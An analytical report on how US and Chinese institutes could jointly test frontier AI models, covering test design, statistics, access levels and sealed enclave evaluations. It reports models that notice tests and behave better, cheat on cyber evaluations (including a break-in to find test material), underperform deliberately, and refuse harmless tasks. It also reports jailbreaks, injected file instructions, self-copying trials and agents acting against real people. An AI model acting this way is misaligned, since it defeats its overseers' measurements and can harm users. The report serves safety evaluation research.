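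Nobody has fully explained China's absence. China did not commit to the Network in Seoul, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed separate safety commitments there. It also had no official institute to send to San Francisco, though individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) considers bureaucratic delay, deliberate exclusion and fear of a public snub as explanations, and concludes that the story "remains unclear". ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* adds pride as a possible reason, since China wants to lead on AI governance and would have been copying a British and American idea. Li and Li's *Can't leave China out of AI* (2024), published shortly before the San Francisco meeting, objected to Beijing's exclusion from global norm-setting.

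China has had an institute since February 2025 but the Network still has not admitted it, so politics on one side or both explains its absence better than the lack of a suitable body. The members also have a practical reason for caution, because they might share less about cyber and biological tests with a Chinese delegation present. They could address this by inviting Chinese experts only to sessions on methods, much as the organisers did in San Francisco.

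### Whether China's network could be a counterpart

China's institute, CnAISDA, is a coalition of eight institutions that includes Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, it had no secretariat or executive body in early 2025, and Tsinghua answered its phone calls.

CnAISDA does not test models itself, but some of its members do. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. These institutions have tested for problems ranging from outputs that harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the work is sometimes unclear. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance also tests models but is not a member,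 although its director, Zeng Yi, helped build CnAISDA.

The China Center for Information Industry Development is the member most likely to trouble an American partner. It belongs to the industry ministry, has little connection with AI, and says it provides testing services for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there for administrative support or to speak for industrial development. Either way, an American institute would want to know which members could read a shared result.

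CnAISDA could therefore represent China in an expert exchange now. To run a test, it would have to hand the work to a member with the right skills, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory is an obvious candidate. CnAISDA could not commit Beijing to act on the results because, as the Asia Society points out, China has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risk. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also found that CnAISDA faced obstacles in turning its ambition into influence.

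### Mixed teams

Daniel Castro of ITIF proposes joint red-team exercises, in which researchers from both countries look for ways to misuse an advanced model. Universities or an international body could run them with strict intellectual property protections. He would begin with something simpler, a shared record of incidents in which AI systems produced malicious code or otherwise failed.

Several Chinese publications make similar suggestions. An opinion article in the state-run Beijing Review (2026) favours joint approaches to safety assessment and red-teaming. Xiao's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* supports joint discussions on safety testing. A Tsinghua CISS publication proposes joint or parallel scenario exercises about system failures and misread signals. These exercises need not involve a model, since officials can rehearse an emergency through discussion.

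Companies would be unlikely to give a mixed team their newest closed models, so the team would mostly study open-weight ones. These are still useful to study because the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier at hacking by only months, and both countries face the risks from any model that anyone can download. Governments would get the results late, but the results would cover models that criminals can use.

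Castro also claims that none of this work requires trust, which is too strong. A researcher who finds an unusually powerful jailbreak could hide it from the team and take it home. The team could reduce this risk by doing all its work on shared computers that record every prompt, but a member could still think of an attack and try it later.

### Testing each other's models

In full mutual testing, American and Chinese testers would each examine an unreleased model from the other country. A precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists used their own instruments to measure a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites, while the hosts kept control of the bomb. Similarly, a developer could keep the model's weights on its own machines and let the visiting testers send in tasks.

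A visiting Chinese team that repeated the ten attempts of the Kimi K3 test with an American model could still leave with a record of up to a billion tokens showing how the model reads, plans and recovers from mistakes. That record would be valuable for distillation. The developer could keep the full record and release only the score, but the visitors would then have to trust its account of what happened.

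American officials might also see little to gain. They can already test China's open-weight models without asking Beijing, while Chinese institutions cannot access the most restricted American models. In July 2026 the United States still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. The analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, called Chinese access "politically radioactive". The exchange would be fairer if it covered only unreleased models. If more Chinese companies follow Alibaba in keeping their best models closed, Washington will have more reason to want access.

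For now, mutual testing between the two countries would require the American government to authorise the access it restricted in June. Mutual testing is more realistic among allies. Britain already tests American models, and if Britain built a frontier model, letting American testers examine it would be a small step.

### A neutral host

A third country could test both sides' models and report to each. Singapore is the strongest candidate. It has its own AI safety institute, and China Focus takes Singapore's 2025 conference as evidence that both sides will accept the country as a meeting place. But Singapore belongs to the Network alongside the United States, so Beijing might doubt its neutrality.

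Switzerland is outside the Network and hosted the official talks on AI between the United States and China in Geneva in 2024. Its government laboratory at Spiez analyses suspected chemical weapons for the international body that enforces the ban on them. That experience would help the laboratory handle evidence that two hostile governments both want to dispute, but not test the full capabilities of a frontier model.

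A UN body would suit China, which has generally preferred to discuss AI governance at the UN. The United States is much less likely to agree to one. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The UN would also have to create a testing staff, because its new scientific panel on AI assesses existing research and does not test models.

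Any host would attract spies, and a small country might find it hard to publish a result that embarrassed a superpower. These risks can be partly avoided. If the models stayed with their developers and the host connected to them remotely, a thief who broke into the host's systems would find test questions and scores but no weights. The two governments could also agree beforehand that the host will send them both every result at the same time, so that neither has time to pressure the host. Singapore could begin without anyone's permission by testing open-weight models from both countries.

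### A joint laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes removing the question of whose model is being tested by merging two leading companies, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one laboratory, playfully named OpenSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investment into it. The staff would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would split the computing power for running the models about equally.

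They argue that because copying a model costs almost nothing, the leader in an AI race could let its rival catch up at once by sharing its model, which no country can do with a fleet of submarines. Disarmament would mean giving up medicines and economic growth as well as weapons, so they think sharing is the better option. In the worked game, a state that gets the same model as its rival has an L close to 1, where caution is always the better choice.

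The laboratory would need to test both national versions as well as the base model. Further training can weaken safeguards, so either version could be dangerous even if the base model passed. If the countries adapted their versions in private, they would again face the problem of testing a rival's model.

A more serious weakness is that each country could run a secret project. Goldstein and Salib welcome leaks between the two countries' researchers, but those leaks would also help a secret project, which could add its own discoveries to everything the joint laboratory knew. Goldstein and Salib answer that the laboratory would stay ahead because it would have the best researchers and the largest stock of computing power. That works only if each government can check that the other has not kept a comparable stock elsewhere. Two governments that could check this reliably could also enforce a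 much less drastic agreement that let Google and Alibaba keep competing.

### How much trust each option needs

A more ambitious option can require less trust than a modest one. Even if neither government believes anything the other says, they can still exchange methods, pursue safety in parallel and let a mixed team study open-weight models. Joint red-teaming of open-weight models requires less trust than parallel testing because either side can download the same model and repeat the test.

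Parallel testing suits rivals that expect each other to be roughly honest about a narrow question and would notice a gross lie. If they distrust each other but both trust Singapore or Switzerland, a neutral host is the better choice for unreleased models. Mutual testing requires each side to believe that the visiting testers won't steal, so for now it suits only allies. A joint laboratory would need so much trust that two countries able to run one would probably no longer be in a dangerous race.

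The United States and China are near the bottom of this scale. They could start a regular expert exchange and a mixed team on open-weight models at the same time, since neither project depends on the other's success. They could run parallel tests for loss of control once both had shown that they get similar scores from the same public model.

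## Running the tests and comparing the results

Two institutes can give the same model the same test and get different scores. One may allow the model more computing time, translate the questions differently or apply a stricter definition of a pass. Since 2024, allied governments have been measuring how much these choices affect scores, mostly on models not considered dangerous.

### Planning one shared test

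Suppose an American institute and a Chinese one want to test whether an open-weight model uses passwords without authorisation, a minor form of loss of control. They need a claim that the results could disprove, such as "When the model comes across an administrator's password during an ordinary office task, it uses the password less than 5% of the time." "The model respects its limits" would be too vague. If each institute runs 200 separate tasks, it can be 95% confident of the claim only if the model uses the password in four of them or fewer.

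Next, the institutes make sure they are testing the same version of the model. Each can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights, and matching fingerprints show that both have the same file. A company that serves a closed model over the internet could update it between the American run and the Chinese one, so it would have to set aside a frozen copy for both. This would not prove that customers use the same copy.

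Each task needs a legitimate goal and a believable reason for the password to be left exposed. The task must also be possible to complete without the password, or a model that doesn't use it will look incapable.

The institutes also agree on the tools, the instructions, the number of attempts and the token budget. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. They can try everything out on a few spare tasks but should change nothing once the real run starts. Otherwise either side could keep adjusting the settings until it liked the score.

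After the run, people or another AI model read the logs and decide what happened in each task. Each institute should score the other's logs as well as its own, to show whether a gap between their results comes from the model's behaviour or from the scoring.

### How language and scoring changed results

The International Network, the group of allied testing institutes that China has not joined, held its first joint exercise in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean testers led a trial of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and whether it made up facts that were not in a text it had been given.

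The next exercise, in February 2025, focused on language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated about 700 English prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, producing more than 6,000 translations. Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English.

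The averages hid some much larger gaps. The Japanese team used 251 prompts that tried to trick the models into breaking their instructions. The prompts worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and on the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. An institute that tested the first model only in English would have seriously underestimated its vulnerability.

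Using an AI model as the judge caused further errors. Its ratings differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, human reviewers found 81 unacceptable, but the judge flagged only 41 of these. Relying on the judge alone would have put the share of unacceptable answers at 10% rather than 20%. Many of the answers that judges missed opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

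Human reviewers disagreed too. A French reviewer thought an answer about disabling copyright protection was detailed enough to act on, while an English-speaking reviewer thought a similar answer was not. The Canadian team found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry did not describe an offence in Canada, where the copyright had expired. An American and a Chinese institute would find many more such differences if their test touched on politics or law.

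The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which use software tools as well as answering questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as apply for an official document with an invented identity. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger.

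A large closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average and a smaller open one passed 23%. The models and tasks differed from those in the previous exercise, and a failure did not always mean that the agent had done harm, so these figures are less alarming than they look beside the earlier results. An agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or by mishandling its tools, and in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The institutes should therefore count refusals, technical failures and unauthorised use separately in the password test.

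Two AI judges disagreed with people more often on these longer logs, by 15% to 36% for one judge and 23% to 41% for the other, depending on the language. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people. The same judge would therefore probably make a model look safer than it was to an American institute using English logs, and more dangerous than it was to a Chinese institute using Mandarin logs.

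The exercise led to a smaller test by two members, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI. Their paper, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), covers the kinds of multi-step jobs that companies give to agents in customer service and human resources. Nobody attacks the agent in these tasks. The two institutes wanted to know whether it would leak data through ordinary misunderstanding, for example by failing to recognise that information was sensitive.

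### Which settings mattered

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking part of the third exercise, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) records. They gave two open models 40 professional-level challenges from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 easier ones from another called Intercode. Each model normally had ten attempts at every challenge. The testers then changed one setting at a time:

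| What the testers changed | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Temperature, between 0.55 and 1.15 | One model did worse at high temperatures, and the other barely changed |
| Token limit, from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost none |
| Removing the Python tool or the command-line tool | No significant effect |
| Instructions to reason more or step by step | No significant effect |
| Choice of benchmark | The largest effect, since both models found Cybench much harder |

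The United States is not among the listed participants, but the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench. Rivals could borrow testing software in the same way without meeting.

The result for token limits is out of date because newer models make better use of extra time. One of the two models tested used up its whole budget in 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the budget hardly helped because the model was making no progress. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit changes both the measured ability of agents and how fast the frontier appears to move. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview that April, it allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the standard limit in the 2025 exercise. Two institutes would therefore learn more by testing at several budgets and comparing how performance changes than by agreeing on one limit and keeping it for years.

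They also have to decide what counts as being able to solve a challenge. On 49% of the Intercode challenges, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and the other model did so on 57%. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. One institute could honestly report 10% and another 65%. The higher figure is more useful for judging a hacking risk, because an attacker can usually try again.

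Repeating the same tasks more times does not replace testing on more tasks. In the third exercise, uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Further attempts give a better estimate of how a model handles the chosen tasks, but not of how it would handle different ones.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose the two institutes go on to measure hacking ability. Each draws 200 independent tasks at random from the same large pool and runs the same model once on each task. The first gets a success rate of 42% and the second gets 51%. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance if they repeated the exercise, is

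√(0.42 × 0.58 / 200 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 200) ≈ 0.050

or about 5 percentage points. The gap of 9 points is less than two standard errors. Even if nothing but luck separated the two tests, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. An accusation that either side had cheated would be premature.

With 500 tasks each, the gap between the same scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 0.4% of the time, so the institutes should look for another cause.

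They could do better by giving the model the same 200 tasks. In the first design, one institute may simply have drawn harder tasks. If both use the same ones, this source of variation disappears and they can compare the results task by task. The totals might break down like this:

| | Second institute: success | Second institute: failure |
|---|---|---|
| First institute: success | 76 | 8 |
| First institute: failure | 26 | 90 |

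The scores are still 42% and 51%. The institutes' results agree on 166 tasks, so the gap comes entirely from the other 34. The standard error is now √(8 + 26 − (26 − 8)²/200) / 200, or about 2.8 points. In this example, 200 shared tasks give a slightly more precise comparison than 500 separate tasks each. The gain depends on how often the results agree, and it would vanish if success at one institute were unrelated to success at the other.

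These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks consist of 50 groups of four similar problems, a model that solves one problem in a group will probably solve the others. With a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the 200 tasks provide only as much information as 80 independent ones, and the standard error in the first design rises from 5 points to almost 8. NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, advises testers to state the statistical model behind their analysis, which would disclose assumptions like this one.

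Once luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap, the institutes can use the exchanged logs to look for its cause. Suppose the first institute scores its own logs at 42% and the second institute's at 43%, while the second institute scores the same two sets at 50% and 51%. Nearly all of the gap then comes from the scoring. If both institutes instead score the first institute's logs at 42% and the second's at 51%, the model behaved differently in the two runs. The testers would then compare settings and rerun the tasks, changing one setting at a time.

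Luck affects results much more when there are few runs. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three of ten. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.3% to 45% for Kimi K3 and 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview, so these counts alone cannot show which model was better. Mythos Preview also completed more of the network's 32 steps, averaging 22. Kimi K3 averaged 17, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 16 in April.

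### Tests between allies and between companies

The American and British institutes jointly tested two unreleased models in 2024, with the developers' consent. They published their findings on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November, about a month after its release. The American team found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published their report on OpenAI's o1 in December. In the American team's tests, o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45%), while the best earlier model solved 14 (35%).

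If the two models had attempted different challenges, the standard error would have been 11 points, larger than the gap itself. But they attempted the same ones, and o1 solved everything that any of the earlier models had solved, including four challenges that the best of them had not. If the two models were equally good, all four differences would favour the same model one time in eight, so the result is evidence that o1 is better, but it is not conclusive.

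Governments have since made testing before release more routine. In May 2026, leading American companies agreed to submit models to an interagency group that CAISI oversees, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The group tests for dangers in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, but the administration did not disclose the agreements' details. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced cooperation with the American and British institutes. Both institutes may therefore test the same company's models, which would make their methods easier to compare.

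Companies have also tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI ran its own safety tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already public. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models for the other, and they published the results in August.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and made more mistakes. Whether declining or guessing is better depends on the scoring rule, and the companies had not agreed on one in advance. Each company also knew more about getting good results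 from its own models than from its competitor's.

The exercise let each company look for faults that the other had missed, but it could not produce a reliable ranking. In 2026 the two companies came close to agreeing to test each other's public models again. A shared set of tasks would make the results easier to compare, but testing only public models would still miss dangers that appear first in unreleased ones.

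### Testing Chinese models without asking

CAISI has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models without any agreement with Beijing.

| Model | Date of test | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models | 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | American models led on nearly all |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Eight benchmarks in four areas | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
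| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five areas | About eight months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | Mid-2026 | Includes 41 tasks on attacking browser software and The Last Ones | Scored 24% on the browser tasks and averaged 11 of 32 steps |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, with UK AISI | The same two hacking tests | Scored 32% on the browser tasks and averaged 17 of 32 steps |

The 2025 evaluation also covered price, security and political content. According to dig.watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, CAISI found that the DeepSeek models cost more to use than the American models and repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often. With a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

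A single overall score would hide how much the gap between models varies by subject and how much a model's answers depend on the language of the test. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on one mathematics benchmark, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but only 40% on Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. CAISI also found that the Kimi model agreed with about 26% of a list of Party talking points when it answered in Chinese and about 7% when it answered in English.

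CAISI nevertheless combines results from many tasks into an overall score, using a statistical method that accounts for task difficulty. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI explain that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 200 points more than the earlier Kimi K2.5. If the scale was the same, V4 Pro had about 3.2 times the odds, so it would succeed about 76% of the time on tasks that Kimi K2.5 solved half the time.

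The estimate for Kimi K3 was less certain than those for the other models because it came from the browser tasks alone. The testers examined the model before Moonshot published the weights. Testers who have the weights on their own computers can run any test they like without showing their questions to the developer. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing, which helps them measure its full ability. Once the weights are public, anyone who doubts the published score can repeat the test.

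DeepSeek's estimate of how far V4 Pro trails the US frontier is smaller than CAISI's. dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's estimate of eight months, which is based on V4 Pro performing about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's technical paper puts the lag at roughly three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The technical paper compares the model's reasoning and its work as an agent with those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

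Each side had a reason to prefer its own number, but both may have been honest. Britain's estimate of four to seven months for hacking also included V4 Pro, so two allied institutes reached different figures for the same model by measuring different things. The dispute is fairly narrow, since even DeepSeek accepts that its model was behind. Running one agreed set of tasks would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks.

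Critics have objected more to the purpose of CAISI's work than to its calculations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, who develops open models, replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no hidden malicious code or theft of data and was treating ordinary weaknesses as a threat to national security. His criticism of the presentation is fair, but a model that obeys malicious instructions is dangerous to its users even if nobody designed it that way.

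CAISI's safeguard results also need careful reading, because a tester who runs downloaded weights measures the model without any filters that the company adds to its online service. This is the right test of what a criminal could do with the model, but it may understate the safeguards in the product that most customers use.

CAISI's independence may become harder to defend. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three of its senior officials to report to White House staff. That move would give Chinese officials more reason to regard its findings as part of American policy. Open weights would partly address this problem, because a Chinese laboratory could rerun the public benchmarks and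 publicly report any score it could not reproduce.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers have tested American models in the same one-sided way. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, could create a running copy of themselves without human help. The American model succeeded in 50% of its trials and the Chinese model in 90%. Each model had only about ten trials, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers gave the models tools and told them to copy themselves, so the test measured their ability to do so, not a tendency to escape.

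The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed American and Chinese models for dangers ranging from cyberattacks to deception. For each danger, it set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. None of the models crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people.

Chinese testers can download American open-weight models but have much less access to the leading closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and testers who reach a public version some other way must test it with its safeguards on. CAISI can have those safeguards removed for a test. The two countries' institutes could therefore get very different hacking scores for the same American model because only CAISI had tested it without safeguards.

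### Models that notice the test

A model may behave better when it detects that someone is testing it. Suppose the model in the password test uses the password in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and in 1% of those it suspects are tests. If the American institute's imitation office is so crude that the model suspects a test in 80% of runs, the measured rate will be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. If the Chinese version is more convincing and the model suspects a test in only 30% of runs, the rate will be 7.3%. With enough runs, the claim of "less than 5%" would pass the American test but fail the Chinese one.

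Some agents in the Network's third exercise noticed that they were in a simulation. In one fraud task, an agent created the false identity but remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. In English, the testers counted at least two such cases for one model and five for the other, out of 156 tasks each. They could count only the runs in which the model stated its suspicion, so the true number may have been higher. Seah and colleagues blame much of this on unrealistic tools, although some models became suspicious for no obvious reason.

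Agents can also work out who is testing them. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. In a joint test, a model with this ability could tell an American tester from a Chinese one. The two sides would need to remove names, time zones and network addresses from their environments, or at least make them identical.

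Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave badly. According to Nexairi Mentis's summary of UK AISI's research on four Claude models, the testers found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test without being prompted less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. But fewer remarks do not prove that a model suspects less, because it could notice the test and not mention it.

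A model that recognises it is taking a capability test may look for a shortcut. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. The break-in at Hugging Face, in search of test material, was an extreme example. Cheating can produce a high score without the skill that the testers meant to measure, and a model that deliberately performed poorly would score low despite having the skill. Testers therefore need to read the logs as well as count the successes.

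More realistic tests would make models less suspicious, but they can be dangerous. MLex reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) that UK AISI changed its testing procedures after agents with open internet access acted against real people. A joint test for two rival governments should therefore simulate the internet, even if this makes some models suspicious. The testers could run the same tasks in a crude simulation and a convincing one, and report both results. If the model behaves much better in the crude one, they should not rely on its good behaviour there.

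### When the testers make a mistake

UK AISI disclosed a serious set-up error in its own report on Zero Energy, the difficult simulated network that two OpenAI models solved in late 2026. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the error gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended.

The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before a fault in the testing infrastructure stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

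Despite the error, the test shows that the two Astra models can take over a well-secured network if they begin with that extra access. Only a corrected rerun could show how often they would succeed from the intended starting point. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so if it had the same extra access, the results are still evidence of rapid progress. Even without the error, 12 successes in 12 runs would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% on this network, and would be weak evidence about other networks.

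GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run raises a smaller problem. The testers can report 11 successes out of 11 completed runs, or 11 out of 12. The first is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the model, but a suspicious government might wonder whether the testers had discarded a failure. In a joint test, the two sides should decide beforehand which faults justify excluding a run, and keep the logs of any run they exclude.

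Other set-up errors make a model look less capable or less safe than it is. In the Network's third exercise, an imitation search tool for the software site GitHub rejected commands that work on the real tool, and agents kept using them. Some translators changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed to complete it. These mistakes may have caused some of the failures counted against the models.

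The two institutes can catch many such errors by building the test separately from the same written instructions. Each would then run an older model with a known score before trying the new one. If the older model did much better or worse than before, they would check the set-up first. If UK AISI and a partner had each built Zero Energy this way, they would probably have found the extra access before the first run by checking what each model could open at the start.

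## Protecting secrets and checking that a test was genuine

To test a closed model, either the tester or the developer has to give the other something valuable. If the tester sends its questions to the developer's computers, the developer can read them and train its next model on the answers. Research cited in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) found that leaked questions inflate test scores, and more so for larger models. If the developer instead sends the model's weights to the tester, the tester can copy the model.

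Refusing access protects both secrets, but a Chinese institute that receives only a score cannot tell whether the American company ran the agreed test, used the agreed model or ran anything at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concluded that a developer's self-reports do not replace outside checks.

### What each level of access shows and exposes

| Access | What it can show | What the developer risks | What the tester risks |
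|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use through an interface | How the public product behaves, including its safeguards | Answers that a rival could use for distillation | Every question |
| Use with safeguards removed | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | The same, plus dangerous answers and a login worth stealing | Every question |
| Inspection of internals | Behaviour that replies alone may hide | The weights | Little, if the tester has its own copy |
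| On-site work | Which models exist and how staff use them | Training methods and security plans | Its methods and interests, which staff can observe |

An interface is the connection through which a customer's software sends text to a model and receives replies. The developer can see which account sent each request, so a dishonest developer could direct known testers to a safer model than the one other customers use. Testers can open accounts under other names, but sending many questions about a subject such as nerve agents would soon reveal that they are testers.

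Developers usually have to set up a special version of the model for testing without safeguards, and testers must rely on the developer's claim that its weights match those of the public product. This version's replies are also more dangerous to store, since they may include working attack code.

Some tests require access to a model's weights. In activation probing, testers read the numbers a model computes as it processes text and look for patterns that appear when, for example, the model detects a test. In steering, they change those numbers and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Both methods could help when a model detects a test but does not mention it in its output. *Double Blind Evals* reports that developers grant such access for some high-stakes evaluations, but only to testers with whom they have close relationships.

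Testers with the weights can also calculate how likely the model is to give a particular reply. Suppose a model answers a routine request with a stolen password once in 10,000 times. A tester who can only send requests would need to send about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing that reply. A tester with the weights can find its probability in one calculation, by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, but must know which reply to look for.

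On-site testers can discover things they could not learn by questioning a model, such as whether the company has a stronger one. Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators access like an employee's belongs at this level. These testers also learn secrets that they will remember after they leave. However, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

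### A sealed test, step by step

A sealed test would produce a score from the real weights without showing them to the tester. It relies on decades of work in cryptography and computer science. An essay in Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and let another party confirm that the result is genuine. In *Double Blind Evals*, both parties have secrets to protect, so the weights and the questions both go into an enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

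A test between an American developer and a Chinese institute could work like this:

1. The two sides agree on a test program and publish its code. Each checks that the program only runs the questions and scores the answers.
2. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the weights, a number of perhaps 256 bits. Changing a single weight would produce a different fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights.
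3. The institute adds a long random number to its file of questions and publishes a fingerprint of the result. It can no longer swap in harder questions, and the random number stops the developer from guessing a question and checking the guess.
4. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a statement of exactly which code it is running. Both sides compare this with the published code.
5. Each side sends its secret file to the enclave over an encrypted connection. The enclave recomputes the fingerprints and stops if either one differs.
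6. The enclave runs the test and sends both sides the agreed result, the fingerprints and the chip's signature.
7. The enclave erases everything else and shuts down.

A test score holds far too little information to leak a model's weights. A test with 200 questions has 201 possible scores, which fit into one byte of data. Even at one byte per parameter, a thief would need 2.8 trillion scores to copy out a model the size of Kimi K3. But a corrupt test program could leak a smaller secret, such as a 256-bit encryption key, in 34 scores, so both sides must read the code and limit the number of runs.

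The fingerprint shows which file the enclave tested, but not whether the developer submitted its best model or whether the model performed as well as it could. The seal also hides the logs, which testers need in order to notice cheating, refusals and faulty tools. The two sides could agree beforehand to open a few logs chosen at random, though this would reveal the questions and answers in them. They could also put an AI judge in the enclave, but the judges in the International Network's exercises made many mistakes, and no one could correct such mistakes inside the enclave.

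Step 4 requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, which installs the key that signs the statement. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips offer this kind of protection, but a Chinese developer might suspect that the American government could obtain the key. An American developer would have the same worry about a Huawei chip. The Oxford group thinks the technology can be used today, on a limited scale, for computations of low sensitivity. It expects that governments and companies would have to invest heavily in data-centre security before using it for the most sensitive ones.

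*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran three safety benchmarks in an enclave, using a language model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and gave toxic replies in 2.4% of cases. An uncompressed version scored 54.6% and gave toxic replies in 2.6% of cases. These gaps are small, but a compressed model is a different file with a different fingerprint, so its result does not certify the version that customers use. The enclave can also need several times as much memory as the software it starts from, which is a serious problem for a model with trillions of parameters.

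The prototype does not stop people from extracting secrets from a model through clever prompts once it is in public use. Someone also has to get the weights into the enclave safely. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes transferring confidential data into secure verification facilities and physically protecting the equipment on both sides as key unsolved problems.

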